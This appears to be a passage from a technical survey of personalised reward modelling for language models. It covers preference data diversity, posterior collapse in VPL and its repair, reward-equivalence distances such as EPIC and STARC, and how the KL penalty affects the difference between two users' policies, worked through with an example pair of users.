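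Training a separate reward for each person can also weaken judgements that people share. After Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual users from P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, its accuracy on safety and reasoning benchmarks fell by as much as 20 per cent. Fine-tuning on TL;DR caused no such fall. Some of the difference between two personal rewards may therefore come from this lost accuracy rather than from the users' preferences.

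### When the candidate answers are too alike

Even a perfectly consistent person can reveal a preference only if the answers on offer differ in the relevant way. In PReF's weighted sum, a choice between two answers depends on

λ_1 × (difference in brevity) + λ_2 × (difference in warmth)

If the two answers are always equally warm, the second term is always zero. Ruth and Omar could then judge thousands of pairs without revealing how much warmth matters to either of them.

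In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens with ordinary chatbot questions. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One response was a model's default. The researchers prepared the other three so that two took opposite sides on some value and the third was balanced. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

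Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Some of that spread is chance. Each person saw about fourteen prompts on the two dimensions, so perhaps seven on each. If people chose at random among the three prepared responses, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages over seven prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.15.

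The models varied far less. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, covering only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. Sampling four answers from one model did little to widen the range of values. On average, 15 per cent of these sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30 per cent contained at least one survival answer. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

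They then tested whether models could learn preferences along these dimensions from such answers. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick, from each pair of responses, the one closer to a given value. They trained two Llama models on these choices with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and also tried putting examples in the prompt. GPT-4o then compared the adapted models' answers with the original models' answers. When the candidate responses were independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the target value only about as often as chance, even with PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 different models.

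To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", so that each answer depended on the others in the set. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Models fine-tuned on these candidates won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with the original models. Samples from one model prompted this way were better training data than independent samples from 21 models.

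Human inconsistency can't explain the failure, because GPT-4o made all the choices in the learning tests. The judge agreed with hand labels 86 per cent of the time on the first dimension and 78 per cent on the second, but it was equally accurate with both kinds of candidates. The tests concern four broad values, not individual people. Still, a learner that can't pick up religious tradition from a set of near-identical answers is unlikely to pick up something subtler about Ruth.

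The researchers who ran the survey used the new prompt to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap can show where people disagree about the same prompt, which PRISM cannot show because it has only one person per prompt.

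*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a similar problem in reward models that learn to predict how closely a text matches a user's own writing. When all of a user's candidate texts have nearly the same true score, the model learns little about what makes one better than another. Such users were up to 13 times as likely as others to get a reward model that couldn't rank their texts. Replacing the single predicted score with a probability distribution over scores removed these failures on all five tasks. So even a user with distinct taste may get a poor personal reward if their candidate texts have similar scores.

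### How varied the people have to be

Varied answers reveal a person's weights, but a method like PReF must also learn the shared features, which requires people whose weights vary. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out how much those weights must vary. Conflicting evidence motivated the work. Some studies report gains from personal rewards, while Rezk and colleagues found that global rewards often match or beat personal ones.

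Kang assumes that person i's true reward has PReF's form, λ_i · φ(x, y). A learner repeatedly fits the weights λ_i and the features φ to all the choices so far, then uses the fitted rewards to generate the next candidates. Each time the fitted reward ranks the wrong response highest for a person, Kang records how much lower that response scores than the best one on the person's true reward. The sum of these losses is the regret.

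The proofs also assume that the set of users is finite and that their true rewards belong to the family the learner is fitting. That family must be compact and continuous, which roughly means that its parameters are bounded and small changes in them make small changes in the scores. Finally, for every user and almost every prompt, one response must be better than all the others by at least a fixed margin.

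Now suppose the learner gets the features wrong by an amount g. Person i's score is then wrong by λ_i · g, and the average squared error over all users is

gᵀ G g, where G is the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ

Kang's diversity condition applies to candidate models with nearly correct weights that still give users the wrong top response often enough to cause a fixed loss. It requires the average of gᵀ G g over prompts and responses to stay above some positive number for all such models. An error in the features that changes what people get must therefore also noticeably change some people's scores. The condition holds whenever G has full rank, meaning that every direction in feature space affects at least one user's score.

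Ruth's weights on brevity and warmth (0.8 and 0.2) and Omar's (0.3 and 0.7) point in different directions, so together they make G full rank. If everyone had Ruth's weights, a learner could score an answer one point too low on brevity and four points too high on warmth, and the errors would not show in anyone's choices, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. With Omar's weights, the same errors would make the answer's predicted score 2.5 points too high.

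Kang proves that when the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long learning continues. When it fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a reward fitted once to stored comparisons, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows.

Kang describes user diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but calling it necessary seems to add little under these assumptions. An error can change a user's top response only if it shifts that user's scores by at least half the fixed margin, and a shift that large shows up in the user's choices. With finitely many users and a compact family of rewards, this appears to guarantee the diversity condition, so it could never fail. Kang's theorem for stored comparisons lists only the compactness and margin assumptions. In the population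 of Ruths, the hidden mistake does no harm because it changes no Ruth's scores. It matters when Omar arrives, but the theorem covers only a fixed set of users.

Diversity still affects how much data the learner needs. When people are less varied, it is harder to distinguish a harmful reward from the true one by the choices each predicts, which raises the upper bound on regret. In Kang's simulations with ten varied users, regret flattened well within 200,000 rounds. Those 200,000 rounds amount to 20,000 comparisons per user, about a thousand times as many as a typical person in PRISM supplied.

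Barreto and colleagues deal with newcomers directly. If m people each judge n pairs, the gap between a reward model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is roughly proportional to the square root of

(variation within a person / n + variation between people) / m

Here "variation" means variation in the model's prediction error. More comparisons from the same people shrink only the first term, so even unlimited data from Ruth and Omar would leave an error that only data from more people could reduce. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a new person. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a single reward for everyone is often better, because there is less to learn. In their experiments with language models, the benefit of adapting to the user grew with the number of raters and how much their preferences differed.

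### How VPL can lose the person

Even if Ruth and Omar answer consistently about varied candidates, and the population is varied too, the reward model may fail to use their answers. Kim and Kim found this failure, called posterior collapse, in VPL, a method by Poddar and colleagues that infers a hidden vector z from a person's comparisons.

VPL trains its encoder and its reward model, which is also called the decoder, to maximise

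average over people of [log-probability of the person's choices, given z − c × KL(distribution of z inferred for that person ‖ common prior)]

The first term improves when z helps predict what Ruth chose. The second is a penalty with weight c, separate from the KL penalty on a policy. The encoder gives each dimension of z a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and with a standard normal prior the KL divergence for that dimension is

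½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, when the inferred distribution equals the prior and contains no information about the person. Any information about Ruth in z therefore raises the penalty, and z has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the increase.

The decoder can often predict well without z. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an implementation in which a language model that is still in training encodes the prompt and response. The decoder joins z to this encoding, and a small two-layer network turns the result into a score. The language model can learn from the text alone that people prefer correct answers to outdated ones.

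Collapse can then develop in a few steps:

1. Early in training, z is mostly noise, because the encoder has not yet learned to compress several long pairs of texts into one vector.
2. The decoder predicts better when it gives this noise little weight.
3. With so little weight on z, changes in z barely affect the predictions, so the first term hardly pushes the encoder to improve.
4. The penalty pulls μ towards 0 and σ towards 1 for everyone.
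5. Ruth's z and Omar's z now come from the same distribution, and r(x, y, z) has become r(x, y), a single reward for both.

Once the decoder ignores z, it tends to keep ignoring it, because z is then noise and using it wouldn't improve the predictions. Kim and Kim found that the encoder's means and variances carried some signal at first, then drifted to the prior's values. When they replaced a person's z with random noise, the predicted probabilities hardly changed.

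The penalty is too small to explain the collapse on its own. In their main comparison c is 0.000003 and z has 1,024 dimensions, so moving every mean by a full standard deviation would add about 0.0015 to the loss. A reward model that guesses at random has a log loss of 0.69 per comparison, so even a slightly useful z could lower the log loss by more than the penalty adds. VPL also collapsed when c was ten times smaller. The main problem seems to be that training never reaches a useful z.

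### The swap test and the repair

To check whether z depends on a person's choices, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of each user's pairs and ran the encoder again. The swapped pairs stand for a user with the opposite preferences, so z should change if it represents the user's preferences.

The test used Pets, a simple dataset with one prompt and descriptions of four animals. Its two types of simulated user both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about dogs and cats. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the swap reversed the sign of μ and left the variance almost unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, neither changed, so the encoder gave the same output for a user and that user's exact opposite.

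A z that fails this test is useless, but one that passes may still miss what is particular to the person. The swap reverses every choice, including the ones everyone agrees on. For example, Ruth's opposite would prefer the answer that names Jacob Zuma as president. An encoder could therefore pass by detecting only whether someone generally picks the better answer, and still fail to tell Ruth from Omar.

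Kim and Kim's repair, swap-guided preference learning, builds the behaviour of the working encoder into the training. It has three parts. The first is an extra loss:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, cos is cosine similarity, and η is a small weight. The loss is zero when a user's mean points opposite to the swapped user's and their log-variances point in the same direction. If the encoder ignores the choices and the two means coincide, the part of the loss that compares the means reaches its maximum of 1.

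The second part lets z have a more complicated distribution than a bell curve. It passes z through two transformations of the form

new z = shift + scale × old z

The encoder also outputs a vector c, which the method splits into ½(c − c_swap), which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and ½(c + c_swap), which stays the same. It uses the first part only for the shift and the second only for the scale, so that background information about the texts doesn't obscure the direction of the preference.

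The third part changes how the decoder uses z, converting it into numbers that rescale and shift the encoding of the prompt and response. This lets a clear preference signal have a larger effect than an uncertain one.

Kim and Kim then compared the methods on a harder dataset, in which each simulated user cares about one quality. With two types of user, the qualities are helpfulness and honesty. With four, they also include instruction-following and truthfulness. A dimension of z counts as active if its mean varies noticeably from one set of comparisons to another. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were as follows:

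| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active dimensions, two types | Accuracy, four types | Active dimensions, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary global reward | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

With four types, VPL has no active dimensions and predicts no better than the ordinary reward. It collapsed in the same way at all three penalty weights tested and with the larger model. Any policy trained with that reward would receive the same scores for every user, so any differences between Ruth's policy and Omar's would be noise. With two types, 88 per cent of the dimensions are active, but VPL still does almost no better than the ordinary reward. Its z varies from user to user but carries little information that the decoder can use.

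Poddar and colleagues reported much better results for VPL on their own version of this dataset. Using GPT-2, it reached 74.8 per cent accuracy with two types of user, against 49.8 for a global reward, and 61.5 against 53.5 with four. But they removed the pairs on which all users agreed or had no clear preference. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a global reward cannot do better than 50 per cent. Kim and Kim's global reward reaches 62 per cent with two types, so their data probably contain many pairs on which both types agree. Such pairs are common in feedback from real people, and they let the decoder improve without using z. The two studies also used different language models, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference.

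The repair's extra loss and transformations work much better together than separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model and four types of user, VPL still collapsed when only the extra loss was added, and its accuracy was 57.2 per cent. The transformations alone gave 59.1 per cent, with 11 per cent of dimensions active. Together they gave 62.1 per cent, with 94 per cent of dimensions active, and adding the new decoder raised accuracy to 62.2 per cent.

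The decoder made a larger difference when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the choices to imitate inconsistent users. On the smaller model, the full method still scored 61.4 per cent, but removing the new decoder lowered the score to 58.1, although 80 per cent of dimensions stayed active. When the encoder received two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, the full method's lead over the ordinary reward shrank to 1.2 points.

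All of these users are simulated. GPT-4 scored every response for helpfulness, honesty and the other qualities, and each simulated user picks the response that scored higher on the quality that user cares about. Their choices are therefore consistent, apart from the deliberate flips. The repaired model still gets 38 per cent of these choices wrong, so it recovers only part of what distinguishes the users.

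Kim and Kim also give an objective for training a policy that takes z as an input, but their main results measure how well the reward predicts choices, not how a policy trained on it would behave.

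## When different rewards call for the same behaviour

Even if Ruth's and Omar's rewards capture their tastes correctly and give clearly different scores, the same policy may be best under both, because some of what a reward contains doesn't affect which policy is best.

### One prompt, one answer

Take Ruth's reward and add an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

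Perhaps f adds ten points to every answer about housing and removes five from every answer about cooking. A chatbot can't choose what people ask it, so every policy gains or loses the same amount on average, and their ranking stays the same. The addition doesn't affect the KL-penalised policy either. Rafailov and colleagues write that policy as

policy(y | x) = start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

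where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Adding f(x) multiplies both the top and Z(x) by exp(f(x) / beta), which cancels.

Comparisons can't reveal f(x), because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Two reward models could fit Ruth's choices equally well, and their scores could still differ by ten points on every answer to a housing question. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this difference.

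Multiplying a reward by a positive number also keeps the ranking of policies, and best-of-N still picks the same answers. But the KL-penalised policy depends on r / beta, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving beta. Suppose the starting model gives the curt answer A and the kind answer B equally often, and beta is 1. Ruth's reward, which scores A 2.0 points above B, then produces a policy that gives A 88 per cent of the time. Halving her reward lowers this to 73 per cent, and doubling it raises it to 98 per cent.

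Unlike f(x), the scale of a reward affects comparisons. If someone ranks every answer as Ruth does but chooses less consistently, the reward learned from their choices will have smaller gaps between answers, so their policy will stay closer to the starting model. Their policy and Ruth's would then differ even though they rank the answers identically. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the objection that if comparisons are the only evidence about a reward, its numbers may be meaningful only as a ranking of the answers.

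Best-of-N depends only on the order in which a reward ranks the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N, though it can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. The order of the answers is not enough to determine how a reward ranks policies in general. For example, one reward might score three answers 3, 2 and 0, while another scores them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second. A policy that gives the best and worst answers half the time each averages 1.5 under both, so it is the worse policy under the first reward and the better one under the second. Two rewards rank all policies for a single prompt alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, a standard result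 that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) restate in *STARC*.

### Tasks with several steps

When an assistant takes several steps to complete a task, its early actions affect what it can do later. Each step then has a reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action and s and s′ are the states before and after it. A policy's score is its average total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ once for every step of delay.

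In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, two such rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one reward into the other. Scaling works as it did for the chatbot.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds this to the reward for each step:

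γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an assistant is helping Ruth write to her landlord, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 for the state "letter drafted" and zero for every other state. Drafting the letter earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Leaving that state at the next step subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9. The two cancel, so the assistant has no reason to write drafts for the bonus. One person's reward could add points for the draft in this way, and another's could reward only the finished job, but the assistant should do the same thing under both.

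In general, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(first state), whatever the assistant does. For a chatbot, the first state is the prompt, so potential shaping is the many-step version of adding f(x) to the reward.

The result about shaping comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition to the reward may change it without further assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a simpler test for whether an addition preserves the order of policies. Every policy must be optimal for the addition alone, meaning that no policy can earn more from it than any other.

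S′-redistribution applies when chance partly determines the next state. Suppose the landlord answers half of all letters. One reward gives 4 points if he replies and 0 if he doesn't, and another gives 2 points either way. Sending a letter is worth 2 points on average under both, so they rank all policies alike. If he answered nine letters in ten, sending one would be worth 3.6 points under the first reward and still 2 under the second, so the rewards would no longer be equivalent. S′-redistribution doesn't arise while a model writes a single answer, because the next state is always the text so far plus the token it chose.

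Ranking all policies in the same order is a stricter condition than sharing the same best policy. Skalse and Abate describe a wider class of changes to a reward that keep the optimal policies but may reorder all the others. If two people's rewards differ only in this way, perfect optimisation without a KL penalty would still give both people the same policy.

### A distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a bad way to measure how different they are. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a hundred produces one that is far from the original by this measure, yet ranks all policies in the same order. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

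Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that avoids both problems. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is the square root of (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses EPIC to check that fine-tuning brings reward models closer to the true reward. But EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that order all policies identically.

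STARC, the family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, removes both in three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard version, so that rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise: divide by the size of the result, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For a single prompt, subtracting the average score is enough for the first step. Here are the three answers about the boiler:

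| Answer | Ruth's reward | Omar's reward | Ruth's, standardised | Omar's, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, curt) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.29 | −0.63 |
| B (long, kind) | 1.4 | 2.4 | −0.81 | −0.13 |
| C (short, kind) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The straight-line distance between the last two columns is 1.17. It would be 0 for equivalent rewards, 1.41 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones, so Ruth's and Omar's rewards are quite far apart.

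Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds on what such a distance means for regret, the reward someone loses when a policy serves another reward. Consider any switch between two policies that Omar's reward doesn't count as a loss. The upper bound is

Ruth's loss from the switch ≤ U × (her best possible score − her worst) × distance

The lower bound means that at least one such switch lowers Ruth's score by at least L × (her best possible score − her worst) × distance. U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards.

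If the distance is close to zero, the upper bound means that Omar's best policy serves Ruth almost as well as her own does. The lower bound is less useful for comparing personal policies, because it concerns the worst switch rather than the one training makes. In the boiler example, switching from always giving A to always giving B raises Omar's score from 1.9 to 2.4 and lowers Ruth's by 2.0 points, out of a range of 2.4. But the best policy for each of them always gives C, so if both get their best policies, both read C despite the distance of 1.17.

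A small distance doesn't guarantee similar text either. Suppose two people score every answer the same except their top two. One person scores these 3.80 and 3.79, and the other scores them 3.79 and 3.80. Each would lose only 0.01 under the other's best policy, but one policy always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second, so the total variation between them is 1. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that the best achievable score changes smoothly as the reward changes, but the best policy can jump wherever the top answers tie.

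The distance between two rewards still predicts regret fairly well on average. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial tasks and measured the regret when a policy optimal for one reward was judged by the other. Regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC distance and 0.856 with a comparable version of STARC. However, random rewards seldom favour the same behaviour, whereas people judging answers to the same question may well prefer the same answer.

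### When people share a favourite, and when they don't

Most tests of personal rewards count how many pairs of answers a reward orders correctly. Three hypothetical cases show how misleading this count can be. In each, Ruth and Omar score the same ten answers to a prompt, which form 45 pairs.

In the first case, Ruth and Omar both give 10 points to the same answer, but they score the other nine from 1 to 9 in opposite orders. In the second case, they agree on everything except the top two answers. Ruth gives them 10 and 9, and Omar gives them 9 and 10. The third case is the same as the second, except that each person's favourite gets 100 points instead of 10.

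| | Shared favourite | Top two swapped | Top two swapped, large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs they order the same way | 9 of 45 (20%) | 44 of 45 (98%) | 44 of 45 (98%) |
| Standardised distance | 1.71 | 0.16 | 1.42 |
| Total variation between their best policies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth's loss under Omar's best policy, as a share of her range | 0 | 11% | 92% |

The people who disagree on 80 per cent of pairs have the same best policy, while the best policies of those who agree on 98 per cent have no answer in common. The distance at least separates the second case from the third, where the swap matters a great deal to both people, even though agreement on pairs is the same in both cases.

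Ruth's and Omar's rewards lead to the same behaviour only while the answer they both rank first is available. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent chooses A when it can, but when A is unavailable it chooses C, the option the user likes least. With best-of-N, the favourite is often missing from the samples. If the starting model produces it 5 per cent of the time, sixteen samples include it 56 per cent of the time. In the other 44 per cent of cases, Ruth's reward and Omar's would nearly always pick different answers. With 64 samples, the favourite appears 96 per cent of the time, so more samples make the two policies more alike. The KL penalty also matters, because it keeps some probability on answers ranked below the favourite.

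In the swapped case, if the top two answers are near-paraphrases, a total variation of 1 may correspond to a difference that neither person would notice.

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares the two kinds of accuracy on realistic text. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts in clearly different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. For each answer, they then generated a version of the prompt that made that answer the right one. Of 24 reward models, the best at comparing pairs was correct 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best at picking the right answer from all four was correct 49 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25.

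Zhou and Li conclude that high accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee good best-of-N selection. In their results, though, models that did better on pairs nearly always did better at picking from four as well. Pairwise accuracy can be a reasonable way to rank reward models whose mistakes are spread evenly. It fails when disagreements cluster at the top or bottom of the ranking of responses, as in the invented cases, and people's disagreements might cluster at either end. The benchmark's preferences came from language models, so it can't show where real people's disagreements fall.

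Whether two rewards rank a pair of answers the same way matters most when the policy might end up giving those answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified type of policy that if two rewards differ only on answers the starting model hardly ever gives, the trained policies stay close in total variation. The longer the training, the rarer those answers must be under the starting model, and the required rarity grows exponentially. Which pairs are most informative also depends on how strongly the training method optimises. In simulations by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy predicted policy performance only weakly. The most informative pairs for PPO compared high-ranked answers with middling ones, while those for best-of-N, which optimises less aggressively, compared middling answers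 with poor ones.

Agreement on pairs therefore does not reliably indicate agreement in behaviour. Kim and Kim's repaired reward model predicts about 62 per cent of its simulated users' choices, but a model with that accuracy could pick each user's favourite answer every time or never.

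## What the KL penalty does to differences between people

When Ruth's and Omar's rewards favour different answers, the KL penalty limits how far apart their policies can move. An exact calculation for perfectly optimised policies shows that weakening the penalty moves the policies of some pairs of people further apart but eventually makes those of other pairs the same.

### The best policy for one person

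For a given prompt, let J(q) be the penalised score of a policy q under r_u, the reward of person u:

J(q) = average of r_u(y) under q − beta × KL(q ‖ start)

The best policy has the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, where Z_u makes the probabilities sum to one:

policy_u(y) = start(y) × exp(r_u(y) / beta) / Z_u

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does better. Take any policy q and work out its KL divergence from policy_u. Putting the formula for policy_u into the definition of KL gives

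KL(q ‖ policy_u) = log Z_u + KL(q ‖ start) − (average of r_u under q) / beta

The last two terms add up to −J(q) / beta, so

J(q) = beta × [log Z_u − KL(q ‖ policy_u)]

Z_u doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. J is therefore highest exactly when q equals policy_u.

The proof also means that the reward, the starting model and beta determine a target policy before training begins, and training only moves the policy towards it. Whether Ruth's and Omar's trained policies differ therefore depends on how far apart their targets are and how close training gets to each.

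In Kang's analysis, policies of this form also generate the next candidates, so beta would affect which answers Ruth and Omar get to compare.

### Two people compared

Dividing Ruth's formula by Omar's cancels the starting model:

log [policy_Ruth(y) / policy_Omar(y)] = (r_Ruth(y) − r_Omar(y)) / beta − log(Z_Ruth / Z_Omar)

The last term is the same for every response, so the log ratio of the two policies varies across responses exactly as the difference between the two rewards divided by beta.

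Anything the two rewards share, such as points for correct facts, cancels out of this difference. But it stays in each person's formula, where it helps determine which responses are common. If both rewards heavily favour one answer, Ruth and Omar can disagree strongly about the others, but their disagreement will rarely show.

As in DPO, the formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a reward from a policy. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), a method for personalising a model without retraining it, does this for a policy that wasn't trained with a reward. The method adds a list of attributes such as "Direct" and "Concise" to the prompt. A response's implied reward is then beta times the log of the ratio between its probability with the list and its probability without it, up to a constant. A developer could check two trained policies similarly, by testing whether beta times their log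 ratio matches the difference between their rewards, up to a constant. If it doesn't, training has missed at least one of the target policies.

### Three answers and three penalties

Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer to the boiler question 60 per cent of the time, a curt one 30 per cent and a kind one 10 per cent. Ruth's rewards for these answers, in that order, are (1, 2, 0) and Omar's are (1, 0, 2). Both find the plain answer acceptable, but Ruth likes the curt one best and the kind one least, while Omar has the opposite preference.

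With beta at 1, Ruth's policy gives the three answers weights of 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.10. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.95, gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03.

Now suppose the plain answer also says which council office can force a landlord to make repairs, and both people value that at two points. The rewards become (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), and both people now have the same favourite. The results for both cases, with probabilities in the order plain, curt, kind, are as follows:

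| | beta = 10 | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different favourites** | | | |
| Ruth's policy | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 | 0.41, 0.56, 0.03 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Omar's policy | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| **Shared favourite** | | | |
| Ruth's policy | 0.63, 0.29, 0.08 | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Omar's policy | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.02, 0.06 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
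| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The difference between the two people's rewards is (0, 2, −2) in both cases, so the log ratios vary in the same way. At beta = 1, the odds of a curt answer over a kind one are about 55 times as high under Ruth's policy as under Omar's, whether or not they share a favourite. When they do share one, both policies rarely give curt or kind answers, and the total variation distance between the policies falls from 0.45 to 0.13.

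With a strong penalty, the shared part of the reward hardly matters. Total variation is then roughly

(1 / (2 × beta)) × average distance of (r_Ruth − r_Omar) from its own mean

with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Here that is 0.48 / beta, or 0.048 at beta = 10, close to the exact figures for both cases. Doubling a strong penalty therefore roughly halves the difference between any two people.

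If the difference between two people's rewards varies by at most D from one response to another, the total variation between their policies can't exceed tanh(D / (4 × beta)), whatever the starting model. D is 4 here, so the limit is 0.10 at beta = 10 and 0.76 at beta = 1.

As beta falls, the total variation between the policies rises towards 1 when people have different favourites. When they share a favourite, it rises to about 0.14 near beta = 1.5 and then falls back to zero. A developer who relaxes the penalty to make a model more personal may therefore make the policies more alike on prompts where people want the same thing.

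People may also have more than one favourite answer. Dymetman studies rewards that are 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, and proves that as beta approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to the acceptable answers. Suppose Ruth accepts plain and curt answers and Omar accepts plain and kind ones. Her policy then approaches (0.67, 0.33, 0) and his approaches (0.86, 0, 0.14). The total variation between them approaches 0.33, so their policies overlap a good deal even as the penalty vanishes.

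Dymetman notes that some recent training recipes remove the penalty, which is different from making it very small. When beta is exactly zero, any mixture of Ruth's acceptable answers earns the same reward. One training run could then end with a policy that gives only plain answers and another with a policy that gives only curt ones, and both policies would be optimal under her reward.

All of this applies to one prompt at a time, and a person's taste can change with the prompt. Yu and colleagues describe an annotator who preferred numbered steps in an answer about cooking lasagne but prose in one about cramming. Two people could therefore have nearly identical policies on recipes and very different ones on study advice, even with the same beta throughout.

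### Why probability piles up on one answer

Developers often set beta well below 1, where the formula produces extreme policies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety researchers see after reinforcement learning often results from the objective itself, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

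Their argument compares two responses under one policy:

log [policy(a) / policy(b)] = log [start(a) / start(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / beta

If the starting model gives a and b equally often, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. With beta at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as b if its reward is 0.1 higher. If the rewards are equal, the ratio between the probabilities of a and b stays what it was in the starting model, whatever the value of beta.

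In between, beta determines whether a policy prefers a better answer or a more familiar one. Two responses are equally likely when

r(b) − r(a) = beta × [log start(a) − log start(b)]

In the case with different favourites, Ruth's policy gives the curt answer more often than the plain one once beta falls below 1 / log 2, or 1.44. Omar's policy gives the kind answer more often than the plain one only once beta falls below 1 / log 6, or 0.56, because the starting model gives kind answers less often than curt ones. With beta at 1, Ruth's policy mostly gives her favourite, while Omar's still mostly gives the plain answer. Ruth and Omar feel equally strongly, so this difference comes entirely from the starting model.

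This inequality remains even if everyone's policy has the same target KL divergence. According to the RLHF Book's lecture on the penalty, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted beta during training to reach a target KL divergence. With a common target, someone whose rewards are half the size of Ruth's but otherwise identical would get the same policy as she does. But a target of 1.2 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) would allow Ruth's policy to give the curt answer almost every time, while Omar's would give the kind answer only about 73 per cent of the time. A policy that always gives one answer has a KL divergence equal to −log of that answer's starting probability, which is 1.20 nats for Ruth's answer and 2.30 for Omar's.

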